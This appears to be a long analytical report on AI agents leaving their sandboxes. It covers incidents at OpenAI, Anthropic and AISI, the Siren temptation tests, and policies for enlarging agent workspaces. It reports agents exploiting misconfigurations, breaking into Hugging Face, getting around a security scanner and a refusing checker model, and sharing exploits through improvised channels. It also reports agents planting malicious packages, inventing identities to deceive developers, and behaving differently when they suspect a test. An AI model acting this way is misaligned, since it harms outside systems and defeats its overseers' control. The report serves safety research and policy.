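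Agents were more likely to join the board when they had harder tasks or more time. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to explore their sandboxes and end up on the board. It had given some of them far more reasoning tokens than its customers can use. The larger budget thus raised the risk of contact, although nobody had added a connection.

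OpenAI attributes part of the behaviour to training its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. In later reviews of training records, it found models using improvised channels when that tool was switched off. The overall rate of such communication stayed roughly constant during one training run, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. If OpenAI's explanation is right, teaching a model to collaborate in one workspace can lead it to look for collaborators in another.

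Agents with internet access can contact each other without a shared service. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It included instructions for using accounts it had set up, and agents in later runs found the instructions and used the accounts. The institute had isolated the runs from its other systems, but the open internet connected them to each other.

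AISI's figures are harder to interpret because some of the agents had picked up what earlier ones left behind. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions. AISI ran it 43 times, so its rate was 21 percent, but that calculation treats each run as a separate trial. AISI says that most of the 19 unsanctioned actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. If that agent had stopped early, the rate might have been much lower.

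By the definition used earlier, most of what Claude did in Anthropic's tests was an unexpected use of known skills, since it relied on basic methods Anthropic already knew it could use. What OpenAI's agents did as a group is a better candidate for an unexpected capability, because ExploitGym tested agents one at a time and its scores don't estimate what hundreds of them can do with shared notes.

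### Configuration or capability

In the TechRadar column discussed earlier, Coder's chief executive treats such escapes as configuration errors that good engineering can prevent. Coder sells this kind of environment, so it stands to gain if companies agree, but the incidents give the argument considerable support.

AISI opened its connection deliberately. Anthropic's was open because two companies misunderstood each other, and the one in September was open because a server was misconfigured. Checking the machines' internet access before the tests would have revealed Anthropic's problem. At OpenAI in July, many sandboxes used the same password for the package service, and staff let a suspicious run continue. Modal's customer had left its environment open to everyone. None of these openings required unusual skill from the model.

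Anthropic largely accepts this view of its own case. It describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude followed its task instructions while mistaken about where it was. The research model's run supports this explanation well, since the model stopped by itself when it worked out that its target was real. The explanation is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real but carried on. Anthropic also has a reason to prefer this explanation, since a supplier's network settings are easier to repair than a model's behaviour.

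Others put more weight on the models' abilities. They argue that every large computer system contains errors, and that most of these used to be harmless because nobody found them, but more capable models can find them and use them to get out of the sandbox. OpenAI warns in its report that agents may find and use a single misconfiguration even if everything else is set up perfectly. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

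OpenAI's July incident is the best evidence for this side. The agents found several flaws in the package service that its maker didn't know about, so OpenAI could not have closed them by choosing better settings. OpenAI repaired the service after the first break-in, but agents found another way through within two days. An ordinary company might reasonably have thought a rebuilt service with a known flaw removed was safe to use for a while.

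The engineering side replies that OpenAI should have assumed the service would fail. If a break-in there had led only to another closed network, the unknown flaws would have mattered much less. OpenAI now requires roughly this, and its report says that long-established principles such as least privilege and isolation are as important as ever. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "configuration" means. If it includes the whole design of the network, almost any escape is a configuration error, and the claim that sound engineering would have prevented it is true but not very informative.

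A simple calculation shows how the two explanations fit together:

expected exits = number of flaws × number of runs × chance that a run finds and uses a given flaw

Suppose an environment has 10 flaws and a developer makes 100,000 runs, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of finding and using any given flaw. The expected number of exits is 0.1, so the developer will probably see none and may conclude that the environment is secure. If the next model is 100 times as likely to find each flaw, the expected number rises to 10 in the same environment. To bring it back to 0.1, engineers would have to reduce the average number of flaws per environment from 10 to 0.1, which means about nine in ten environments would have none.

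The engineering side is right that a model could not escape a sandbox with no flaws, however capable it was. But a sandbox's safety record with earlier models is weak evidence about a new one, and the standard engineers have to meet keeps rising, as the other side argues. The calculation also treats runs as independent, but when agents share discoveries, the first to find a flaw can make it available to all the others.

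Evidence about earlier models would help to settle how much ability matters, but there is little of it. Anthropic has run cyber evaluations since February 2025, and the earliest incident it found dates from April 2026. Older models may have been unable to do such things, or may just not have done them. Their environments may also have been offline, and Anthropic's account doesn't say how many were. AISI is still auditing its past tests for similar behaviour.

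According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases at the large AI companies in which agents did things their users didn't want, falsified results or escaped their sandboxes. That number makes it harder to blame one careless company. But the cases involve quite different kinds of misbehaviour, and without knowing how many runs they came from, we can't tell whether they are becoming more frequent or people are looking harder.

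Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that some commentators doubted the developers' accounts and suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new models were. Developers may prefer a story about remarkable models to one about ignored alerts, but OpenAI's report includes the ignored alerts. Hugging Face also discovered the July attack itself and reported it to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved, which is hard to reconcile with a stunt.

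At the time of the September incident, OpenAI had a strong motive to fix its environments and had spent a month working on them, yet still had a misconfigured server that an agent could use. This doesn't settle the argument, because Coder's chief executive could reply, perhaps correctly, that OpenAI hadn't finished the work. But a developer has to decide about connections in the environment it has now. The capability argument is more useful for that decision, because a developer who follows it assumes that some flaws remain and asks what an agent could reach through them.

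Neither explanation covers whether an agent that has a way out will take it. All seven models in AISI's tests had the same open connection, and five of them took no unsanctioned action in a combined 44 runs. That is only about nine runs each, so a model that misbehaved once in twenty runs would probably have shown nothing. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions that its customers' agents use, and found that the models' propensity to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than a hundredth of its previous level.

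## Whether a system stays within its workspace

If changing the harness and instructions can make a model a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems, its propensity to do so is not fixed. It also depends on the task's length and difficulty, what training has rewarded, and perhaps whether the model believes its surroundings are real.

### A model that kept trying

In spring 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models, designed to work by itself for very long periods, had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that when the company let some of its staff use the model, it often kept trying after meeting a sandbox restriction, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. Earlier models had stopped at such restrictions and returned to the user.

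In one internal OpenAI test, a model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit entries on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published its entry. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. If OpenAI had stopped the run after half an hour, it would not have seen the model get out of the sandbox.

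OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

In another case, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model found a way around it and openly said it was doing so. OpenAI's controls checked actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

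OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed all this. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the misses was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage only because it timed out, so the rating seems to reflect the result more than the action.

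OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks, though the report covered only one closely watched deployment. The day after publishing it, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

### Longer and harder tasks

A longer task gives an agent more opportunities to break a rule, even if its likelihood of doing so each time stays the same. Suppose an agent encounters one restriction an hour and tries to get around 1 in 100 of them. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, its chance of trying at least once is 1 percent in a one-hour task and 63 percent in a hundred-hour task.

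The propensity can also rise during the run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. If the agent in this example forgets a rule after 50 hours and then tries to get around 5 restrictions in 100, its chance of making at least one attempt over 100 hours rises from 63 to 95 percent. OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer, but it gives no figures. In the example, perfect memory would only bring the chance back down to 63 percent, which is due to the length of the task.

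OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports how often a monitor flagged two models for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off monitoring. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last response from each conversation, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each write a new one, with another model simulating the tools. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's responses (0.135 percent) and 34 of Astra's (0.063 percent). A session of 100 responses would have about a 13 percent chance of at least one flag with Sol and 6 percent with Astra if responses were independent, but they probably aren't, since an agent that has misused a password once can misuse it again.

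The difficulty of a task matters as well as its length. In July, OpenAI's agents were far more likely to join the improvised message board when they had tasks that no model had solved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* suggests that cyber evaluations in particular produce such behaviour because they favour models that persist, probe their surroundings creatively and work around obstacles. Developers want these traits to some degree, since an agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use on a twenty-hour task, but an agent that also works around prohibitions is dangerous.

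OpenAI tested whether its models can tell the two apart. Each run began just after an agent in a simulated workplace had received a warning or been denied access. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol went against the spirit of the restriction by looking for another way to finish the task in 64 percent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 percent. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that might have stopped the agents.

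### Sandboxes built to tempt

Incidents are a poor guide to how likely agents are to leave their workspace, because nobody knows how many other agents had a way out and ignored it. Anthropic's Siren tests, led by Oscar O'Rahilly and Darya Kaviani, remove that uncertainty by giving every agent a way out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement of 24 November.

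The researchers built 26 sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses and placed something useful outside each one, such as a password, a file or an imitation web service. An agent that escaped entered a second sandbox with no connection to the real world. According to Clubic, a French technology site, the weaknesses were easy to find, so the tests measured whether Claude chose to use them rather than whether it had the skill. The tasks were routine maintenance, and the agent couldn't finish some of them without leaving its sandbox. Notes in the environment contained instructions to search everywhere or reminders that the work was urgent, but none contained permission to leave.

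Anthropic tested six Claude models, without the safeguards of their commercial versions, in more than 1,700 scenarios. It counted separately how often a model reached outside its sandbox, how often it used what it found there, and how often that use was improper, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*.

The four most recent models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. They misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 percent for Mythos 5. In a typical case of misuse, the agent read a password outside the sandbox and used it to run a command, reasoning that its task allowed this.

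The figure for looking outside the workspace is hard to interpret. When the researchers removed different parts of the tempting text, they found that the wording about searching widely and about permissions may have led agents to look outside. An agent that opens a folder because it read a note with instructions to look everywhere is partly following instructions. Misuse is better evidence of a bad propensity, since no reasonable reading of the task allowed it.

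Anthropic also tried several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| A description of the sandbox and six rules, including one to stop and report when the task needs more access | Models left the sandbox 68 to 96% less often |
| A tool for reporting a weakness to the people in charge | The share of scenarios in which models left fell by 7 to 33 percentage points |
| That tool, plus one showing whether another model had already reported the weakness | Recent models left in 1.1 to 10% of scenarios |
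| A second model that checks each command before it runs | Blocked the first command towards the bait in 96 to 100% of replayed misuse cases |
| Rules, reporting tools and command checks together | No misuse by five models, and 0.1% for Mythos 5 |

With the rules in place, recent models left their workspace in about 2 percent of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 left in nearly a quarter. Every model's rate fell by at least 68 percent under the rules, so Mythos 5 must have left in roughly 70 percent or more of scenarios without them.

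The command checks probably work less well than this result suggests, because the researchers had tuned the checker on the same cases. They also tested only command-line commands, while some of Claude Code's tools, including its file readers, bypass the checker. With all the safeguards in place, two models completed about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks that they could have done without leaving the workspace.

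Anthropic now runs Siren before it releases a model. The Free Press Journal reports that the company warned the results don't reflect real-world risk, because the researchers designed the scenarios to make escape easy. Siren is more useful for comparing models or safeguards than for estimating how often either will fail in ordinary use.

### Whether the models knew it was a test

The written reasoning of the four recent models mentioned a possible test in 43 to 67 percent of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36 percent for the two older models. The recent models also behaved better, and Anthropic's researchers don't know whether their caution came from suspecting a test or from training.

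The published figures limit how much of Sonnet 5.5's lower misuse rate voiced suspicion can explain. The model voiced suspicion more often than any other, in 67 percent of scenarios, and its misuse rate over all scenarios was at most 1.6 percent. Even if all the misuse occurred in the other 33 percent, the rate there would be at most 1.6 ÷ 0.33, or about 5 percent, still far below the 25.8 percent for Mythos 5.

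However, a model may suspect that it is being tested and not write this down. In separate experiments on cheating, AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote out any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating, because it decides when to reason in writing. The third classed as unsuspicious may therefore include many cases in which the model suspected a test.

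A model that suspects it is being tested might also behave worse. According to the Russian report *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей* (2026), O'Rahilly said that other experiments at Anthropic had unexpectedly shown that Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real. This fits the case of Anthropic's research model, which stopped once it worked out that its target was real. If the pattern is general, Siren overstates the danger from a model that realises it is being tested. But a model can also mistake the real world for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did before it published its harmful package.

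### AISI's comparison of three OpenAI models

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a comparison of models in which the newest did worst. The institute had built a simulation of circumstances similar to those of its July incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions and Mythos 5 took the rest. The agent had a difficult cyber task at which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access that appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of the agent's actions, so it could not reach any real system.

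AISI measured how often models completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity.

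A completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to finish it. If Sol had attempted attacks as often as Astra but succeeded about a fifth as often, their completion rates would be the same as those reported. But AISI reports that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the other two, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The rate also varies with the version of the test or the way of counting. In an earlier AISI result, included in OpenAI's system card, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent.

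Astra often asked for permission before attacking, an improvement on its predecessors Sol and GPT-5.5, which never did. The harness answered every question with the same automated instruction to use its best judgement, so no request got an actual decision. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. AISI regards this as the main limit on its results. If Astra attacks only when it recognises a simulation, the tests are much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

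### What clear instructions change

AISI also changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, and the number of runs with out-of-scope behaviour fell from 60 in 499 to 2 in 500. Anthropic and OpenAI ran similar comparisons:

| Test | Model | Without the explicit rules | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siren: leaving the sandbox | Four recent Claude models | 21–32% | About 2% or less |
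| AISI's simulation: acting outside the task | GPT-6 Astra | 12% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's simulated workplaces: any unintended harm | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI's simulated workplaces: any unintended harm | GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Under the rules in OpenAI's test, an agent must stop and get the user's approval before certain actions, such as a purchase. The rules cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. But an agent has no reason to ask for approval if it doesn't realise it is leaking private data, and Astra's leaks stayed at about 4 percent with or without the rules.

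These are large effects for a few sentences, and they suggest that much of the misbehaviour comes from agents reading their instructions too permissively. OpenAI similarly attributes most of the misbehaviour it sees in coding work to models being too eager to finish and assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. When Anthropic re-created its own incidents, one model stopped only after researchers told it plainly that it had no authorisation, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*.

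But people can only write down the rules they think of, and an agent can also receive instructions from elsewhere. OpenAI's long-running model had a clear instruction to post only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions instead. Two runs in 500 would also add up to a substantial number at a company that makes millions of runs, if many of them present the same incentive.

### Whether more capable models stray more

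Astra is much better than Sol at attacking computers. AISI tested both on a well-defended simulated company network, where the agent had to take administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in every run it completed and Sol in none. A mistake in the network's router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. Together with the supply-chain results, the difference between the two models could suggest that propensity rises with capability.

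OpenAI's own tests of the same two models suggest the opposite. For some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no authority to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3 percent of runs. In another test, a second model refused to let the agent run a command. Sol then tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, and Astra in none.

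The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* suggests that the contradiction arose because OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing the underlying problem. It bases this on Astra's gains, which are largest on tests that resemble known incidents and much smaller in realistic work settings. The post understates some of the improvement. It describes minor flags in the coding simulation as almost equally common for both models, but they fell from 19.5 to 13.6 percent of tasks. The twofold to threefold gain it reports for workplaces matches OpenAI's results only when the agents had the approval rules. Without those rules, the gain was more than fivefold.

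OpenAI replies that it built no training environments specifically to target the bait test, and that it created the test with refused commands after Astra's training ended. Another, simpler explanation for the uneven gains is that a model can more easily learn to leave a clearly forbidden target alone than learn how far an ambiguous request extends. Still, AISI's result fits the post's argument fairly well, because Astra did worse than its predecessor on a test that was designed outside the company and had a less explicit boundary.

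Anthropic's results suggest that training matters more than capability. Haiku 5.5 is one of the company's smaller models, yet its misuse rate is in the same narrow range as Mythos 5.2's. Clubic reports that Mythos 5.2 relied less and less on what it found outside its workspace as reinforcement learning went on, and O'Rahilly thinks extra training against breaking rules may be a main reason for the improvement. In one of OpenAI's training runs, however, serious cases of unauthorised sharing between agents rose sharply. Reinforcement learning can evidently make such behaviour more or less likely, depending on what it rewards.

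Nobody has properly separated the effects of capability and training, because each new model differs from the last in both. A cleaner experiment would be to take two copies of one model, give only one of them the training about boundaries, and run both through tests that neither the developer nor the models had seen. According to AISI, finding failures that no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open problem.

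Re-creations of old incidents are also a demanding test for newer models. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on re-creations of its own past incidents, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82 percent to between 31 and 33 percent. That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.1 had misused the bait in only 12.7 percent of Siren's scenarios, so a good score on one set of temptations doesn't ensure a good score on another.

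A model that is less likely to misuse a way out can still cause more harm if it finds more of them. Siren can't show this, because every model can easily find the weaknesses in it. Misuse fell by a factor of about 16 from Mythos 5 to the worst of the recent models. If a new model matched that drop but were 100 times as likely to find a flaw in a properly built sandbox, as in the earlier example, the expected number of harmful exits would be about six times as high.

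## Deciding when to enlarge a workspace

An agent with few tokens, no network and no contact with other agents can do little harm, so a developer worried about these risks could keep every workspace small. But tests in a small workspace are a poor guide to what the model will do in a larger one, and models are usually given a larger one eventually.

In AISI's simulated network attack, no model finished all 32 steps with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer who never tested above 10 million tokens would have recorded no complete attacks, and a customer with a larger budget might have been the first to see one. The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that developers should set their danger thresholds with a safety margin, because outsiders will elicit more from a model after its release than any team of testers can.

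Some dangerous capabilities are also defined by what a model can do with ample tools and access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks as Astra being able, "with the right tools and access", to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A test that withholds those tools can't rule out this ability.

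Developers also use very large workspaces themselves. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI gives this as one reason it controls research more tightly than released products, since a research set-up can be larger than any customer's.

However, a test that gives a model generous resources can itself cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test meant to show the most they could do. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had also hacked another organisation's system, according to an article on a congressman's website (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). An independent testing company had misconfigured the environment, which let the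 model reach the internet. A gap in the boundary matters most in this kind of test, because the model has extra resources and may not have finished its safety training.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of the workspace. A developer can multiply the tokens, memory and offline tools in a sealed sandbox without exposing anyone outside, as long as the sandbox holds, but a live network connection exposes other people as soon as it opens. It is therefore sensible to test an agent in a larger workspace and behind a stronger boundary than it will have in use, with imitation services instead of live ones, and then to enlarge the workspace one part at a time.

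How large each step should be is mostly guesswork. On the same debated question for training, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in training computation. Even a threefold increase between tests might therefore be too much. Nobody has shown that the same numbers hold for workspaces, but the large gains AISI measured from a twentyfold increase in token budget suggest that twentyfold steps are too large.

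OpenAI did something like this in reverse after the July incident. According to its August account, it stopped its frontier models from running code or using tools with possible internet access in its research clusters, soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided about each workload separately. It also ran smaller training jobs to check its safeguards before going ahead with its largest one.

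### An example with numbers

Suppose a company's coding agent can use up to 2 million tokens per task and has no network connection. The company wants to raise the limit to 10 million tokens and keep the agent offline. It first tests the agent with 100 million tokens in a sandbox enclosed in an extra virtual machine, with fake passwords inside the sandbox and a monitor that can stop the run.

A tenfold margin can be reasonable even if each agent will only ever get 10 million tokens, because ten agents that share notes have 100 million between them. OpenAI's agents passed projects on when their tokens ran out. A better harness can also let an agent do more with the same number of tokens.

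The company decides in advance what would stop the enlargement. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of this kind: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and development or release waits until they are. Here the company commits to keeping the budget at 2 million tokens if the agent completes a simulated 32-step attack in any of 20 runs, until it has stronger protections. It then gets these invented results:

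| Tokens used so far | Average steps completed | Complete attacks in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 6 | 0 |
| 10 million | 13 | 0 |
| 30 million | 20 | 0 |
| 100 million | 27 | 3 |

Because the tests produced three complete attacks, the company does not enlarge the workspace. If it had tested only the budget it planned to grant, it would have seen no complete attacks and gone ahead. Writing the rule down before testing matters because someone who has seen these results could easily argue that the agent will never have 100 million tokens.

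A pass would have been weaker evidence than it looks. If the agent had a 5 percent chance of completing the attack in each run, 20 runs would miss it about 36 percent of the time. With 60 runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 5 percent.

The company also wants to know how often the agent tries to leave its sandbox, which is much harder to measure. If the company sees no attempts in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95 percent confidence. For an agent that does 100,000 tasks a day, that would mean up to 1,000 attempts a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without an attempt, or 3 trillion tokens at 100 million per run. No company is likely to do this for every change, so the company has to rely on the barriers and monitoring, and treat even one serious attempt in a test as a reason to stop and investigate.

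Suppose the company strengthens its protections, repeats the test and grants the 10 million tokens. Next it wants to connect the agent to a store of software packages. A network connection can't meaningfully be made ten times larger, so the margin has to take a different form. The company could plant a weakness in a copy of the package store, with an imitation internet behind it, and see what the agent does when it finds the way through. Anthropic's Siren tests work much like this.

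The agent should have its new token budget during that test, because the two enlargements may interact. An agent with 2 million tokens might miss a weakness that it would find with 10 million. Adding one part at a time helps the company trace a bad result to its cause, but only if each test includes all the earlier additions.

Releasing a model greatly enlarges its workspace, because customers connect it to whatever they like. A company can act on a bad test result even when the model is nearly ready for release. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Its head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes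 the interview and finds the reasons compelling.

### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries use these written arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI developers, who would have to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

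An argument that an agent is safe "in a given context" may depend on the agent having no network connection, in which case it fails once somebody adds one. A developer who records which parts of the workspace the argument relies on can see which changes require a new argument.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

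The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, track how often models recognise a test, and set a recognition rate that blocks further progress. They should use checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to attack the sandbox and every service the model could access. They should also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks harmless might learn to conceal its intentions.

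According to thezvi, the guidelines also include formal dissents, in which staff imagine how a run might go wrong, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Thezvi would add the board and some technical staff so that the power to stop a run isn't limited to one level of management. He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. That would help staff decide whether to enlarge a workspace, because an attempt that fails in a small workspace may succeed in a larger one.

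In October, OpenAI added a requirement for the environment rather than the model. The safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed now include "high-compute red-teaming", according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses, as OpenAI's agents did before training resumed.

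The amount of computation matters because training gives agents many chances to find a flaw. If an ordinary training agent found a particular flaw once in 10 million runs, OpenAI could expect ten discoveries over 100 million runs. A red team with 10,000 runs would expect to find it once only if each of its agents were 1,000 times as likely to find it as an ordinary agent. Giving the red team's agents more tokens and explicitly telling them to look for flaws might achieve that, but a quick check before training would not.

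OpenAI reported that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. They may still have found routes that were difficult to exploit, or that the monitors would have noticed. The argument that training is safe therefore still depends on the monitoring as well as the sandbox's isolation.

The September guidelines apply only to RL training. They don't cover later use by OpenAI's staff and then its customers, although a model's access grows most at those stages.

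### What triggers a new test

Developers designed their safety policies around new models, so their triggers for testing tend to concern training. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* summarises the company's first framework as calling for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training computation doubled. Raising a fixed model's token budget fiftyfold would not trigger these tests.

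METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the leading developers' policies committed them to tests designed to elicit a model's full capabilities, typically during training, before release and after release. A test after release may also catch gains from new tools, but only if the testers use those tools. The comparison predates version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so it doesn't show what Anthropic requires now.

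Google DeepMind's policy uses "alert thresholds", which are test results that suggest a model is close to a dangerous capability. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a rule that the company's governance bodies review and approve the response plan when a model reaches one. The tests can detect the effect of a larger workspace only if somebody repeats them with the larger budget.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Including unreleased models closes a gap, because the research model behind most of the July attack was never due for release. But whether a model is Critical depends on what it can do with the right tools, so the company has to test it with those tools before the rule can take effect.

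OpenAI's November rules come closest to treating a larger workspace as a reason to test the same model again. A model needs a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether its protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". Moving to staff use gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack, source code and internal systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. Before this move, OpenAI replays past coding sessions to see how the model behaves and tests whether it gets around restrictions.

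These reviews take place between stages, so they could miss a change made within a stage, such as a token budget ten times larger, a notebook shared by a thousand agents, or a harness that preserves the model's reasoning. Such a harness greatly raised Astra's puzzle scores, and a review that checks for new permissions would probably miss it.

European and Californian law adds further duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its risk processes apply to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal use, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

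Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a second-hand summary, says that under the EU rules OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. An integration is a connection to another product or service, so the duty to revise covers part of the workspace.

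Six months is a long time for an agent whose harness changes every week, so most of the protection depends on the duty to revise a report after a change. That duty works only if the company recognises that the change increased the risk, and it may need a test to find that out. A simpler rule would require a short test whenever a developer raises a budget beyond the level it last tested, opens a connection, lets agents communicate or changes how a harness handles memory, with a fuller test if the result is bad.

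### What caution costs

The tests in the example above would take fairly little compute. Twenty runs at 100 million tokens each use 2 billion tokens, ten times as many as the same runs at 10 million. If each agent uses 5 million tokens an hour and the runs happen in parallel, they take 20 hours.

OpenAI's repairs took much longer and led it to pause training twice. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause announced in August was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though the incident also showed they were urgent. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole delay to one bad test, but a few days of extra testing would be short by comparison.

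Monitoring uses computing power every day. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20 percent to the computing power used for inference, which makes it a sixth of the combined total and a smaller share of a cluster that also does other work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this share by describing it as a fifth of a computing cluster spent on policing other models. The added computing is still substantial, and eWeek expects it to make it harder for new companies to enter frontier development.

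METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the frontier, starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. A frontier company could also start with these for small changes to a workspace and reserve the 100-million-token tests for changes that look important.

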